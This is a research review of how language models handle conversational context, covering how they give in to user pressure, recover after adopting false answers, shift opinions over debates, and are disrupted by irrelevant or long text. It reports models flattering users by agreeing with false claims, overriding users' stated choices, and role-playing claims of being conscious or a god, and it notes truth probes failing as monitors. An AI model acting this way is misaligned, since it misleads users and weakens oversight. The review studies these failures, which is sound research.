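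An instruction to put accuracy first cut unwarranted agreement to 3.1 percent for GPT-6 Astra and 7.4 percent for Gemini, but it also made the models colder. In a separate set of scenarios, Gemini ignored or misrepresented what users had said about their feelings and circumstances, or overrode their choices, 41.8 percent of the time, up from 5.5 percent. A longer instruction that also asked for warmth kept these failures rare and still reduced unwarranted agreement, to 8.2 percent for GPT-6 Astra and 24.9 percent for Gemini. The researchers had tuned that instruction to their own scoring rules, so it may work less well elsewhere. With either the ordinary prompt or the accuracy prompt, none of the eight models refused to change its position when the user supplied good evidence.

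### Freezing the conversation at the first false answer

The 25-turn test stops when the model collapses, so it can't show whether the model would have returned to the right answer. In *Knowledge After Collapse*, Dutta, Patil and Bajaj (2026) start their main measurements at the collapse, using a method they call Knowledge Answer Divergence.

A model must first correctly answer a factual question asked in two different wordings. The user then sends up to four messages, all naming the same false answer. The user contradicts the model in the first, claims certainty in the second, insists in the third, and says in the fourth that a trusted reference confirms the answer. As soon as the model explicitly gives the false answer, the program saves the conversation. Each later test starts from its own copy of the saved conversation, so one test can't influence another.

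The main experiment used 1,500 questions and eight small open models. The models passed the two-wording check on only 1.5 to 20.9 percent of the questions, so the results concern a small, selected set of facts. The table leaves out a model that passed on only 22 questions. The table's first column gives the percentage of eligible questions on which a model adopted the false answer, and the other columns give the percentage of correct answers after the model had adopted the false answer.

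| | Adopted the false answer | Correct when asked again in the same conversation | Correct in a fresh context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 2B | 89.7 | 54.0 | 95.4 |
| Qwen 3.5 4B | 82.6 | 93.0 | 97.5 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 55.4 | 89.9 | 95.0 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 95.9 | 10.8 | 78.5 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 95.8 | 8.0 | 89.0 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen 7B | 92.5 | 100.0 | 87.1 |
| R1-0528-Qwen3 8B | 51.7 | 83.3 | 91.1 |

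The larger Qwen models adopted false answers less often. This was also true on the 78 questions that all three sizes could answer correctly, where the 9B model's adoption rate was 44.9 percentage points lower than the 2B model's. Llama 3.2 3B and R1-Distill-Qwen 7B adopted false answers at almost the same rate, but when the user later asked them to set the earlier claims aside, the R1 model answered correctly every time and Llama did so only 8 percent of the time. Most of the larger models here gave the false answer only while the user was asking for it.

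A further test compared pressure messages spread over four turns with the same messages packed into the last turn. Spreading them out raised Qwen 3.5 4B's adoption rate from 19.1 to 46.4 percent but made no clear difference to Llama 3.2 3B or R1-0528-Qwen3 8B.

The wording of the pressure also matters. The researchers took a standard one-message contradiction and wrote twelve alternative wordings, such as "I might be misremembering, but I think the answer is...". On average, these lowered adoption by 13 points in Qwen 3.5 4B, 22 in Llama 3.2 3B and 29 in R1-0528-Qwen3 8B, though some raised it in Qwen 3.5 4B. When users disagreed politely over four turns, Qwen 3.5 4B gave in only three times. The high adoption rates in the table therefore reflect one forceful script more than users in general.

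Some of the questions were also faulty. Two of the researchers checked 690 by hand and, after a further review, accepted 457. A rerun on 300 accepted questions gave adoption rates of 92.2, 76.4 and 40.7 percent for the three Qwen models, so the larger models still did better.

### Which part of the history keeps the error going

The main experiment ended fresh contexts and continued conversations with different questions, so their results are hard to compare. Dutta and colleagues therefore took 46 saved conversations in which Llama 3.2 3B had adopted a false answer, changed only the history, and ended each version with the same question. They ran this test twice, the second time also holding the random seed constant for each conversation. The table shows how many of the 46 answers were correct.

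| What remained before the final question | Earlier run | Corrected run |
|---|---|---|
| The whole conversation | 7 | 16 |
| Only the first question and the model's correct answer | 23 | 32 |
| The first question and a neutral acknowledgement | not tested | 42 |
| Nothing | 42 | 41 |

The same conversations gave 7 correct answers in one run and 16 in the other. The researchers had not kept an exact record of the earlier requests and could not fully explain the change, so comparisons within a run are more trustworthy than comparisons between runs. In the corrected run, the difference between 16 and 42 is far too large to be due to chance. The corresponding differences for Qwen 3.5 4B (27 and 30 out of 31) and R1-0528-Qwen3 8B (30 and 33 out of 34) are small enough that they could be due to chance.

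Strangely, Llama did worse with its own correct answer in view (32) than with no answer in view (41), although the difference could be chance. The final question asked the model to answer from its own knowledge, "disregarding any prior claims". When only the correct exchange remained, the only claim to disregard was the model's own right answer. That might explain why, in 13 of its 14 failures, Llama gave neither the right answer nor the false one the user had pushed.

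The earlier run also gives some evidence that the model's own false answer affects its later ones. Replacing the user's last message with neutral text but leaving the model's false reply raised the number of correct answers from 7 to 9, while deleting both raised it to 20. But in a separate comparison of 167 saved conversations, it made little difference whether the false answer appeared as the model's own reply or as a quotation marked unverified. Averaged over two models, the difference in later false answers was within ten percentage points.

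The way the whole history presented the claim mattered much more. When the history asserted the falsehood and included the model's false reply, 70 of the 167 later answers were false, compared with 13 when it presented the claim as an unverified quotation. Nearly all of this difference came from Llama. On this evidence, an unchallenged falsehood in the conversation does more harm than any tendency the model may have to stay consistent with itself.

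### Asking a model to ignore the pressure

Shnaidman (2026), in *Reset Is Not Recovery*, approached the same problem with multiple-choice questions, which make it possible to compare exact probabilities. Seven open models with 1.5 to 14 billion weights each answered 500 questions from each of two collections. A user argued for a fixed wrong answer with growing insistence and then tried to undo the damage. The measure is

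remaining effect = P(wrong answer after the repair) − P(wrong answer with no pressure)

On the harder collection, MMLU-Pro, Mistral-7B at first gave the wrong answer a probability of 0.09. The pressure raised this to 0.92, and a request to ignore everything said earlier lowered it only to 0.75. On the other collection, TruthfulQA, Qwen2.5-7B recovered almost completely: the probability it gave the wrong answer rose from 0.10 to 0.93 under pressure and fell to 0.11 after the request.

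The effect remaining after such a request averaged 0.30 over all models and questions. It was between 0.05 and 0.17 when the conversation mentioned the wrong answer without a user arguing for it. The user's insistence therefore added to the effect of the words being present, though part of that addition may come from the model's own intermediate answers, which Shnaidman's conversations kept.

The next table counts how many of the 14 combinations of model and collection returned to normal after each repair.

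| Repair | Combinations that recovered |
|---|---|
| The user asks the model to ignore the pressure | 2 |
| The user admits that the claim was wrong | 2 |
| A system instruction warns about the pressure | 2 |
| The model verifies the answer itself | 3 |
| A neutral summary replaces the conversation | 11 |
| A reconstruction of the facts and task replaces it | 12 |
| Software deletes the pressure | 14 |

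A combination counted as recovered only if it met five strict conditions at once, including an average accuracy within one percentage point of the original, so one that failed might still have come close. The 14 out of 14 result for deletion is nearly guaranteed, because deleting the pressure leaves a conversation almost the same as one that never contained it.

In the five combinations with the most persistent errors, the remaining effect was 0.46 with the full history. Deleting the most forceful message reduced it to 0.41, and deleting the two most forceful reduced it to 0.28. The effect disappeared only when the mildest message was also deleted.

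This evidence doesn't establish that users should start a new chat whenever a model has given in. Dutta and colleagues also tested six larger open models, with 20 to 120 billion weights, through outside providers. These models adopted false answers in only 4.0 to 21.6 percent of cases. After 79 of the 87 adoptions, the model answered correctly when asked again in the same conversation, compared with 75 in a fresh context. Resets brought no general benefit because these models usually corrected themselves without one. The strongest evidence for resets comes from Llama 3.2 3B, and these experiments used versions of the small models that stored each weight in only about four bits to save memory. Neither study tested recovery in the leading commercial systems.

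### Resets that discard the truth

A fresh context also removes anything useful that the user has said. Dutta and colleagues tested a rule that automatically asked a model the question twice in fresh contexts whenever it changed its answer. The rule kept the answer if both replies agreed, and otherwise gave none. Lasting false answers fell from 2 in 200 to none. But when the user had corrected a real mistake, right answers fell from 163 in 200 to none, because the fresh contexts did not contain the correction.

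Adding evidence avoids this loss. Shnaidman kept the whole conversation and added a trusted statement based on the known correct answer. Average accuracy was 92.9 percent, compared with 36.8 percent after a simple request to ignore the pressure. A real system would first have to find such a statement and establish that it was trustworthy.

Evidence can also fail to produce a right answer. In another experiment by Dutta and colleagues, models were given a user's false correction alongside a verified passage that contradicted it, and only 24 of 115 answers were right. When the user stated the right answer without evidence, 108 of 115 were right. The models in that experiment mostly followed the user's latest claim, whether or not a reliable source supported it. Shnaidman's evidence may have worked much better because there was no new false claim beside it.

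### Opinions that change over ten rounds

*Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) studied how models change their views on questions such as moral dilemmas, which have no correct answer to recover. Changing such a view in response to an argument may be reasonable, whereas a model that switches from Kubrick to Hitchcock has made a mistake. The paper's figures therefore do not measure how easily a model loses a fact.

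In one experiment, a model chose between a statement and its opposite, debated the subject with another model for ten rounds, and then chose again. GPT-5 changed its choice in 54.7 percent of cases and Claude Sonnet 4 in 24.9 percent. When the other model used a set persuasion technique, such as supplying relevant facts, GPT-5's rate rose as high as 72.7 percent.

On a separate scale from 0 to 100, GPT-5's answers moved an average of 29.2 points away from its original position. The 54.7 percent rate doesn't measure the size of that shift, because a model that was nearly undecided can change its choice after a slight push. Half of the questions were moral dilemmas, and the rest were requests that one model in the pair had accepted and the other had refused, so disagreement was likely from the start.

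Reading had a weaker effect than debate. The models read long works by political and historical figures, up to 80,000 words, and answered 51 survey questions on matters such as gun control. Grok 4 changed 27.2 percent of its answers and GPT-5 changed 13.5 percent. Overall, GPT-5's answers moved 7.2 points in a conservative direction after conservative works and 1.4 points in a progressive direction after progressive ones, so many individual changes must have gone in opposite directions and cancelled out. Random variation probably explains few of GPT-5's changes, since the model changed only 1.7 percent of its answers when it did its own research on the same figures.

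Geng and colleagues also gave the models tasks in which the choice of a tool implied an opinion, much as booking a vegan restaurant suggests support for veganism. GPT-5's choices shifted in 40.6 percent of cases after debate, and Grok 4's in 23.3 percent after reading. These rates are fairly close to those for the two models' stated opinions, but the match was weaker for other models. Claude Sonnet 4 changed its actions in 40.0 percent of cases after debate but its stated opinions in only 24.9 percent. Even when the overall rates are similar, a model may not have changed its words and its actions on the same questions. Stated opinions mostly shifted in the first few rounds, while actions kept changing as the conversation went on.

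### Whether the internal signs of truth move too

In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) used a truth probe, the kind of classifier described earlier, to follow Google's Gemma 3 27B through a conversation. They trained the probe on general yes-or-no questions and included examples in which the user had asked for the opposite of the truth, to keep it from merely detecting the answer the model was about to give.

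They then replayed conversations in which an assistant came to claim that it was conscious, or that chakras have spiritual power and that it was a god. Partway through, the classifier began to score false answers on the topic as true and true ones as false, while its scores for general facts stayed roughly the same. The percentage of questions that the model itself answered correctly followed a similar pattern.

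| Questions about | No conversation | After the consciousness conversation | After the chakra conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0 | 95.0 | 95.0 |
| Consciousness | 86.4 | 36.4 | |
| Chakras | 77.8 | | 0 |

The change was somewhat weaker in the 12B version of Gemma and slight in the 4B version, so greater size did not reduce it. The change was also much weaker when the model had written a science-fiction story on a similar theme.

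Lampinen and colleagues think the model was playing a part rather than changing its beliefs. In a scripted argument between two copies of a model about whether they were conscious, the scores swung back and forth with whichever side was speaking. That is hard to reconcile with a lasting change of belief and fits the earlier evidence that models often play along with a false prompt. When the researchers added an exchange to the chakra conversation in which the assistant criticised its earlier claims, the scores moved part of the way back. They tested only a few conversations, most of them deliberately extreme, and did not establish that these internal states cause the answers. A classifier of this kind is still a poor way to monitor long conversations, because it can fail on the subject under discussion.

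## Irrelevant text and the answer changes that averages hide

Unlike a false claim, a run of examples or an insistent user, irrelevant text gives a model no reason to change its answer. If someone pasted a page of gibberish above "Who directed *2001: A Space Odyssey*?", a person would skip the gibberish and answer Kubrick. Adding gibberish often changes a language model's average score very little, but on a minority of questions it makes the right answer far more or less likely.

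### Ten thousand tokens of invented words

Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026), in *The Illusion of Robustness*, invented words such as "grfogdm" and "pufozu" from random letters and used them to fill ten texts of 10,000 tokens each. They placed these texts before questions from four public benchmarks: MMLU-Pro (multiple-choice questions on academic subjects), GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science), Humanity's Last Exam (very hard expert questions) and SimpleQA Verified (short factual questions). They used 190 questions from GPQA-Diamond and 500 from each of the others. Eight models answered every question 20 times without added text and 20 times with it, twice for each of the ten texts. The researchers turned reasoning off, or used the lowest setting in the two models where it can't be turned off.

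GPT-5.5's average accuracy moved by at most 0.9 points on any benchmark. An average can stay still because nothing happened or because gains and losses cancelled out, so Zhang and colleagues defined two further measures. Write Δᵢ for the accuracy on question i with the added text minus the accuracy without it. For N questions,

average change = (1/N) Σ Δᵢ

instability = (1/N) Σ |Δᵢ|

worst-tail degradation = the average loss on the tenth of the questions with the lowest Δᵢ

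Suppose added text raises the chance of a right answer from 0.3 to 0.8 on one of ten questions, lowers it from 0.9 to 0.4 on another, and leaves the other eight unchanged. The average change is 0, because +0.5 and −0.5 cancel. Instability is (0.5 + 0.5)/10, or 0.1. The worst tenth is the one question where the chance fell, so worst-tail degradation is 0.5.

Chance alone can produce such changes. If a model gets a question right half the time, the difference in accuracy between two sets of 20 answers has a standard deviation of about 16 points, even when the added text has no effect. Taking absolute values makes this noise look like instability, and choosing the worst tenth of questions favors the unlucky ones. To correct for this, the researchers drew both sets of answers from the runs without added text, calculated the two measures expected by chance, and subtracted them from the raw values.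 GPT-5.5's raw worst-tail degradation on MMLU-Pro was 20.6 points. Subtracting the 10.6 points expected by chance leaves 10.0.

The table gives the corrected results in percentage points. The last column shows each model's worst result across the four benchmarks, and the other columns show results for MMLU-Pro.

| | Accuracy without the text | Average change | Instability | Worst-tail degradation | Highest on any benchmark |
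|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 80.2 | +0.3 | 2.4 | 10.0 | 12.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.2 | −2.1 | 4.6 | 26.2 | 26.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.0 | 0.0 | 4.3 | 19.7 | 22.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 79.0 | +0.2 | 4.8 | 15.9 | 27.4 |
| Grok 4.20 | 67.9 | +0.1 | 5.4 | 21.4 | 22.7 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 74.9 | −3.6 | 8.3 | 47.3 | 53.2 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 77.4 | −0.6 | 3.6 | 15.3 | 15.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 81.7 | +2.3 | 5.9 | 17.6 | 34.4 |

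Mistral Large 3's 53.2 comes from GPQA, where the worst tenth is 19 questions. On those, the invented words made it lose more than half of the possible marks. The subtraction may be too large. A second method chooses the worst tenth using half the answers and measures the loss on the other half, so that bad luck in the selection can't inflate the result. It gives a loss of 61.7 points for Mistral Large 3 on GPQA and 15.6 for GPT-5.5.

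Accuracy on most questions hardly changed. On MMLU-Pro, the tenth of questions that improved most and the tenth that worsened most together accounted for 88 percent of the total change. Some averages also shifted, with DeepSeek-V4-Pro losing 5.9 points on SimpleQA and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite gaining 8.5 on GPQA. Low instability can also mean that a model had few correct answers to lose, as with GPT-4.1 on Humanity's Last Exam, where it was right only 3.8 percent of the time to begin with.

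### What changes in a single answer

GPT-5.4 correctly answered that Liverpool came second in Group C of the 2018–19 Champions League, but it answered Napoli when the invented words were added. It first chose 19 for 22/2 + 9, then reworked the sum and settled on 20. With the invented words, it stopped at 19. The text could also help. GPT-5.4 chose Z, which is not a vowel, when asked which vowel lacks a vertical axis of symmetry, but it correctly chose E with the added text.

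For questions on which GPT-5.4's accuracy changed by more than 20 points, Zhang and colleagues had GPT-5.5 compare right and wrong answers and classify the errors. Among the errors that the irrelevant text introduced, 62 percent on MMLU-Pro were calculation mistakes and 96 percent on SimpleQA were wrong facts. On MMLU-Pro, answering a different question from the one asked accounted for 21 percent of the errors that the text removed and 6 percent of those it introduced.

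Part of the explanation may be how a network mixes all the text in its context. In *The Intrusion Pathway*, Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues (2026) found that putting "Computers are useful" before "The capital of Germany is" lowered the score for "Berlin" in small open models, even though the stored information about Germany was effectively intact. But invented words carry far fewer associations than "computers" and hardly overlap with the answers, so a tendency to copy words from the context can't account for all of the effect.

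The gains from the invented words were more likely chance corrections, from a disturbance that also made other answers wrong, than a benefit of giving the network more tokens to compute with. *Reading Between the Dots* (2026) found that extra tokens helped on some tasks when the filler stood between the question and the answer. With 50 counting tokens there, a Kimi model's score on a task that required adding two facts rose from 27.3 to 35.6 percent. Filler placed before the question brought no benefit, because the network can't yet use the question at that point, and the invented words also came before the question.

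### Why different models stumble on different questions

Different models had trouble with largely different questions, which is evidence against some questions simply being fragile. The average correlation between two models' changes was 0.00 on both MMLU-Pro and SimpleQA. Two models' lists of the 50 most harmed MMLU-Pro questions had about eight in common, compared with the five expected by chance.

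Noise does not explain the lack of agreement, because each model has a repeatable pattern of its own. When Zhang and colleagues split one model's answers into random halves, the changes in the two halves had an average correlation of 0.73 on MMLU-Pro.

That pattern seems to depend on details of the weights. On an older benchmark, the raw version of a Gemma model and the assistant made from it had a correlation of only 0.01, although the two share most of their training. In Olmo 3, whose developers publish versions saved at many stages of training, the set of affected questions changed most during two fairly short late stages. The researchers leave the cause open, but it may be that the right answer and its nearest rival have close scores on different questions in different models, and that the added text shifts those scores in a direction that depends on the weights.

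A model's uncertainty about a question can be estimated from how often it answers correctly without any added text. Researchers have measured this uncertainty as s(1 − s), where s is the success rate, so it is largest when s is one half. Added text should shift uncertain answers more, because a fall of 1 in the log-odds lowers a probability of 50 percent to 27 percent, but lowers 98 percent only to 95 percent.

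In GPT-5.4, uncertainty predicted the size of the change, with a correlation of 0.21 when the two were measured on separate sets of answers. That is modest, though noise would have limited even a perfect relationship to about 0.43. The relationship also held for changes in log-odds, so the arithmetic of probabilities doesn't fully explain it. Uncertainty barely predicted whether the text would help or harm. Ambiguous wording, as judged by three other models, predicted neither the size nor the direction of the change.

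### Other kinds of text, length and reasoning effort

People don't normally paste invented words into prompts, so Zhang and colleagues also gave GPT-5.4 random tokens, random web pages, and 20 earlier turns in which it had answered other questions from the same benchmark. All three changed individual answers. The earlier turns caused the most instability, perhaps because they look most like the task. The invented words caused the largest losses on MMLU-Pro but the smallest on SimpleQA. Different kinds of text affected partly overlapping sets of questions, with average correlations of 0.37 on MMLU-Pro and 0.24 on SimpleQA.

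Ten tokens of invented words had a measurable effect. GPT-5.4's worst-tail degradation kept growing up to 10,000 tokens, while GPT-5.5's levelled off after 100. Longer text also produced different changes, not just larger ones. In GPT-5.4, the changes after 10 tokens correlated at 0.59 with those after 100 tokens but only 0.08 with those after 10,000, so a test with short text would not identify the questions whose answers change in a long context.

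Reasoning before answering reduced the worst-tail losses. Most of the improvement in GPT-5.4 came from going from no reasoning to low effort, and going from medium to high did not reduce these losses further. High effort removed most of the calculation errors but left cases in which the model misread the problem or applied the wrong rule. Prompting GPT-4.1 to think step by step cut its worst-tail degradation on MMLU-Pro from 19.7 to 6.4 points, but on SimpleQA only from 11.8 to 7.6. This makes sense if step-by-step reasoning helps more with calculation than with recalling facts.

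### When irrelevant text cuts the reasoning short

Irrelevant text can impair reasoning itself. In *Reasoning Shift*, Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev (2026) put long extracts from Shakespeare's plays before 400 olympiad mathematics problems.

| | Accuracy, problem alone (%) | After Shakespeare (%) | Reasoning tokens, problem alone | After Shakespeare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 74.5 | 67.8 | 28,771 | 16,415 |
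| Gemma 4 31B | 72.7 | 67.0 | 9,240 | 6,252 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 73.8 | 64.0 | 24,180 | 11,876 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 82.8 | 80.3 | 23,090 | 19,879 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 74.8 | 70.8 | 29,615 | 23,380 |

The models still identified the task correctly. In the written reasoning that the researchers read, the model described the plays as irrelevant and moved on. Its checking after a first answer shrank the most. To test this, the researchers cut the last 64 tokens from nearly finished reasoning by Qwen3-32B and let the model continue. It stopped within the next 64 tokens 21 percent of the time with no added text and 46 percent of the time with 16,000 tokens of added text, and the word "wait" became half as common.

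Models can reason much less and lose little accuracy. Gemini 3 Flash wrote 74 percent less on GPQA when the problem followed an unrelated one in the same conversation, but its accuracy fell only from 89.6 to 88.7 percent. In closer tests of two models, accuracy fell mainly on medium and hard problems. At high effort, however, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 reasoned for about as long with the invented words as without them.

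Rodionov and colleagues recovered only part of the lost accuracy when they added a sentence telling Gemma 4 31B to check everything again, which raised its accuracy from 67.0 to 68.3 percent. When they also removed the Shakespeare text before the model checked, accuracy reached 71.8 percent, close to the original 72.7 percent.

Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in the Noise*, also found that average scores fell, in tests ranging from science questions to customer-service tasks. A random document lowered all 11 of Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores, including its GPQA score from 84.4 to 72.0. The largest drop they reported from random documents was 64 percent, for a small DeepSeek model. That drop is so large largely because they used a harmonic mean, which gives very low scores great weight, and one of the model's scores fell from 10.2 to 1.7. The ordinary mean of the same 11 scores fell 25 percent,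 from 48.5 to 36.2. *When Irrelevant Text Matters* (2026) tested models that read both images and text, and found that irrelevant text usually lowered accuracy and made "yes" answers rarer, so the changes tended to go in one direction and did not cancel out.

Three of these studies tested gpt-oss-120b on GPQA. Its score fell 2.1 points after invented words, 2.9 after a random document and 20.7 after Shakespeare. The invented-word test used low reasoning effort, so the model had less reasoning to lose. A stable average in one test is therefore weak evidence that the average will hold with a different text or setting.

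### Length without the search

Long inputs also make the relevant passage harder to find. Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, tried to measure the effect of length without that difficulty. They put the information needed for a problem first, then up to 30,000 tokens of filler, then the question. In separate runs, they asked the model to copy the problem exactly. Llama-3.1-8B copied 970 of 1,000 problems without a mistake at the full length, but its accuracy in solving them fell by 24.2 percent.

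The filler in that test was essays, which could have distracted the models, so Du and colleagues replaced it with blank space. They later masked the filler, which kept the models from attending to it but still counted its tokens when numbering positions. With 30,000 masked tokens, Llama lost 21.1 points on MMLU, the predecessor of MMLU-Pro, and a Mistral model lost 11.8. Du and colleagues concluded that length alone hurts performance. With blank space, GPT-4o lost at most 8.5 points on any of their four tasks, so the effect was smaller in a larger model.

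Liu (2026) replied directly in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*. Masking leaves a long gap in the position numbers, which never occurs in training. To test the gap's effect, Liu hid a four-digit code in 32,000 tokens of neutral text and asked Qwen2.5-1.5B for it. The model was right 96 to 99 percent of the time when the text was visible, depending on the filler, but only 48 to 54 percent of the time when the same text was masked. Visible text did this much damage only when it contained rival values for the same code, the kind of interference described earlier.

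Blank space was also a poor control. On MMLU, the same model scored 59.1 percent with no filler, 57.5 percent after 4,096 tokens of neutral text, 53.9 percent when that text was masked, and 36.0 percent after 4,096 tokens of blank space. This undermines much of the earlier evidence that length alone is harmful, but it does not establish whether length alone harms reasoning. Liu did not test visible neutral text on MMLU beyond 4,096 tokens, and the retrieval models had at most three billion weights.

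Results from newer models on realistic documents suggest that length matters most when the evidence is scattered. In *Beyond Context Length*, Qin, Barker and colleagues (2026) collected 6,550 questions about texts of 32,000 to 256,000 tokens and gave them to four models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash. Answering a question typically required less than one percent of the text. Scores fell sharply with length when the evidence was spread across the document but stayed relatively stable when it was in one area. The number of dependent reasoning steps mattered about as much as length. Within the same kind of task, scores were 1.6 points lower when the number of steps was fairly high than when it was fairly low, and the same comparison for length showed a 1.7-point drop. These are associations between existing questions, and harder questions may differ in other ways.

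Search systems often return documents that are on the right subject but don't contain the answer, a middle case between gibberish and a rival answer. In *The First Drop of Ink*, Gao, Chen and Huang (2026) kept the context at a fixed length and replaced a growing share of harmless filler with such documents. In one test at 128,000 tokens, replacing the first tenth of the filler caused 58 percent of Qwen2.5-7B's total drop in performance.

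Their explanation uses the attention formula. Suppose the passage with the answer has an attention score of 9, a related document 8 and an unrelated one 1. Among 100 unrelated documents, the right passage gets e⁹/(e⁹ + 100e¹), or 97 percent of the attention. Replacing ten of them with related documents cuts its share to 21 percent. Replacing the other 90 cuts it only to 3 percent, because most of the attention had already shifted to the first ten. Removing half of the related documents would then achieve little. Gao and colleagues found that filtering helped mainly by making the context shorter, unless it removed nearly all the related documents.

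### Testing each question repeatedly

To find out whether irrelevant text affects a model, a developer has to ask each question many times with the text and many times without it. If the model answers a question correctly half the time, one answer with the text and one without will differ in correctness half the time, even when the text has no effect.

The choice of questions also affects the measured change in accuracy. Many experiments on false context, including that of Fastowski and Kasneci, keep only questions that the model first answered correctly. Accuracy on those questions can only fall, so if added text would correct some answers and spoil others, the test records only the spoiled ones. This may partly explain why one unrelated sentence lowered Mistral-7B's accuracy in their test.

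Reporting the result also takes more than one number. *Labels, Sources and Routes* (2026) points out that the rate of changed answers, the rate of harmful changes and the net change in accuracy measure different things, since an answer can change from one wrong option to another. *BrainBench* (2026), a test of common sense, reports both average accuracy over ten runs and the share of questions that a model gets right every time. A model could score 80 percent on the first measure and 50 percent on the second. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) proposes a similar split for reworded questions, separating those a model gets right in every wording from those it gets right in at least one.

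An average over many answers suits a chatbot that handles many unrelated questions. It is less informative about an agent, which usually acts on a single answer at each step and may carry a mistake into the next. The better guide for an agent is the worst-tail figure, measured with the kinds of logs, web pages and earlier turns that normally fill its context. A list of another model's fragile questions would help little, and further training may make the developer's own list out of date.

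This testing is expensive, because twenty answers to each of 500 questions in each of two conditions come to 20,000 answers per model. A developer could save money by first running the questions without the added text, then spending most of the repeats on those with uncertain answers. But uncertainty predicts failures only modestly, so some of the worst failures would be on questions whose answers had seemed certain.

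## Methods that change how much weight context gets

A model that ignored its context completely would pass nearly every test described so far that uses false text. It would answer "Kubrick" however often the prompt named Hitchcock. But it would also keep naming a company's old chief executive after reading that a new one had been appointed, and it would reject a user's correction of a real mistake. A test that uses only false text therefore can't distinguish a model that judges its context well from one that ignores it.

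What a model should do depends on which source is right:

| | Stored knowledge right | Stored knowledge wrong or out of date |
|---|---|---|
| Context right | Either source gives the right answer | Follow the context |
| Context wrong | Keep the stored answer | Find another source or admit doubt |

A model that always follows the text gets the top row right, and one that always relies on stored knowledge gets the left column right. To do better, a model has to tell an accurate update from a plausible falsehood, which look alike at first because both contradict what the weights encode. The table doesn't cover irrelevant text, because a model given such text should use its stored answer whether or not that answer is right.

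Interventions on attention heads, such as the JuICE method of Li and colleagues, leave this choice to a person.

### Training on relevant and irrelevant text

At Google, Li and colleagues tried to build both aims into one model in *Large Language Models with Controllable Working Memory*, which first appeared in 2022. Their method, knowledge-aware fine-tuning (KAFT), trains a model to follow the rule for relevant and irrelevant text given in the first section. Write M for the model before this training, M′ for the model after it, q for the question and c for the context. The goal is

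M′(c + q) = the answer that c gives, if c is relevant

M′(c + q) = M(q), if c is irrelevant

A passage is relevant only if an answer follows from it, so a passage on the right subject that gives no answer is irrelevant. The model has to determine whether each passage is relevant, and it learns to add a short label to its answer.

| Text before the question | Answer in the training example | Label | What the example teaches |
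|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant and true | The true answer | From context | Take the answer from the text |
| Relevant, with a false answer swapped in | The false answer | From context | Prefer the text to stored knowledge |
| Irrelevant | The model's own earlier answer | Irrelevant context | Fall back on stored knowledge |
| None | The model's own earlier answer | Empty context | Answer from stored knowledge |

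In one of the altered passages, officials met in Russia, rather than Hungary, to dissolve the Warsaw Pact. The training example gives Russia as the answer.

Training a model on its own earlier answers, though some are wrong, avoids a problem with ordinary training data, which pairs each question with the true answer even when the accompanying passage doesn't contain it. From many such pairs, a model learns to ignore the passage. Li and colleagues measured this on questions that all their models could answer unaided, using passages with a false answer swapped in. After ordinary training, Google's PaLM model with 62 billion weights gave the passage's answer 15 percent of the time. After training on cleaner pairs, it did so 52 percent of the time, although those pairs included no swapped answers. With the full method, the largest PaLM model followed such passages 24 times as often as after ordinary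 training.

The largest model also resisted irrelevant passages six times as well as after ordinary training, and 1.6 times as well as before any fine-tuning. This measure is lenient because it counts a success whenever most of the answer's words don't come from the passage, even if the answer is wrong. The model did not noticeably memorize the swapped answers. When Li and colleagues asked the same questions without any text, the largest model's answers matched the false ones 0.7 percent of the time, compared with 0.6 percent before.

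In 2022 the main concern was that large models ignored text that contradicted what they had learned. The newer models in Jeripity Venkata's test did the opposite, giving the false sentence's answer 85 to 99 percent of the time. Training on swapped answers therefore reinforces a behaviour that many models already show too much, and KAFT has no examples in which the model should reject text that is relevant but false. The part of KAFT that remains most useful is probably its training on irrelevant text.

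Yandex's *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a technical report from November, describes a new model that came to rely too heavily on the documents it was given. To teach it to use long texts, Yandex's engineers had added synthetic training questions that it could answer from supplied documents. Its scores on long-text tests rose. But when the engineers tested it on factual questions, adding related documents that did not contain the answer cut its scores by 30 to 40 percent in relative terms, so a score of 60 would fall to between 36 and 42. After the engineers added training questions with irrelevant text, the loss shrank to 10 percent.

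Some of the original loss may have come from the design of the test. Each prompt began with four worked examples, and in the version with documents, each example came with a document that contained its answer, which set a pattern of finding the answer in the document. The comparison also covers only documents without the answer, so it doesn't show whether the extra training made the model less likely to use a document that contains it.

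### Instruction tuning and the user's word

Assistant training, also called instruction tuning, trains a model on examples of requests and good replies. In *Exploring the Impact of Instruction-Tuning on LLM's Susceptibility to Misinformation*, Han, Jang and colleagues (2025) asked whether this makes models more likely to accept falsehoods, and from which source. They gave four open models a paragraph arguing for a wrong answer, placed either in a user's message or in the assistant's own earlier turn. The table shows how often the models adopted the wrong answer, in percent, for one collection of factual questions.

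| | From the user, before tuning | From the user, after | From the assistant, before | From the assistant, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 52.3 | 77.3 | 66.4 | 47.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 52.7 | 92.4 | 65.9 | 88.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 68.6 | 84.6 | 78.7 | 86.0 |
| Mistral-7B | 54.6 | 84.3 | 62.4 | 82.9 |

Before tuning, every model adopted more falsehoods from the assistant's turn than from the user's. After tuning, this reversed for every model except Qwen. Han and colleagues conclude that tuning shifts susceptibility from the assistant to the user. But on these questions, three of the four models also became more likely to adopt falsehoods from the assistant's turn.

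Part of the rise could be because the prompt told the models to choose an answer "based on the document", and tuning is meant to make models follow such instructions. Du, Wastl and colleagues gave no such instruction in their test of 19 wordings, and they found that tuning usually made models less likely to follow a false claim. Han and colleagues also had to improvise a conversation format for the raw models, which have no standard one, and this makes their before-and-after comparison less exact.

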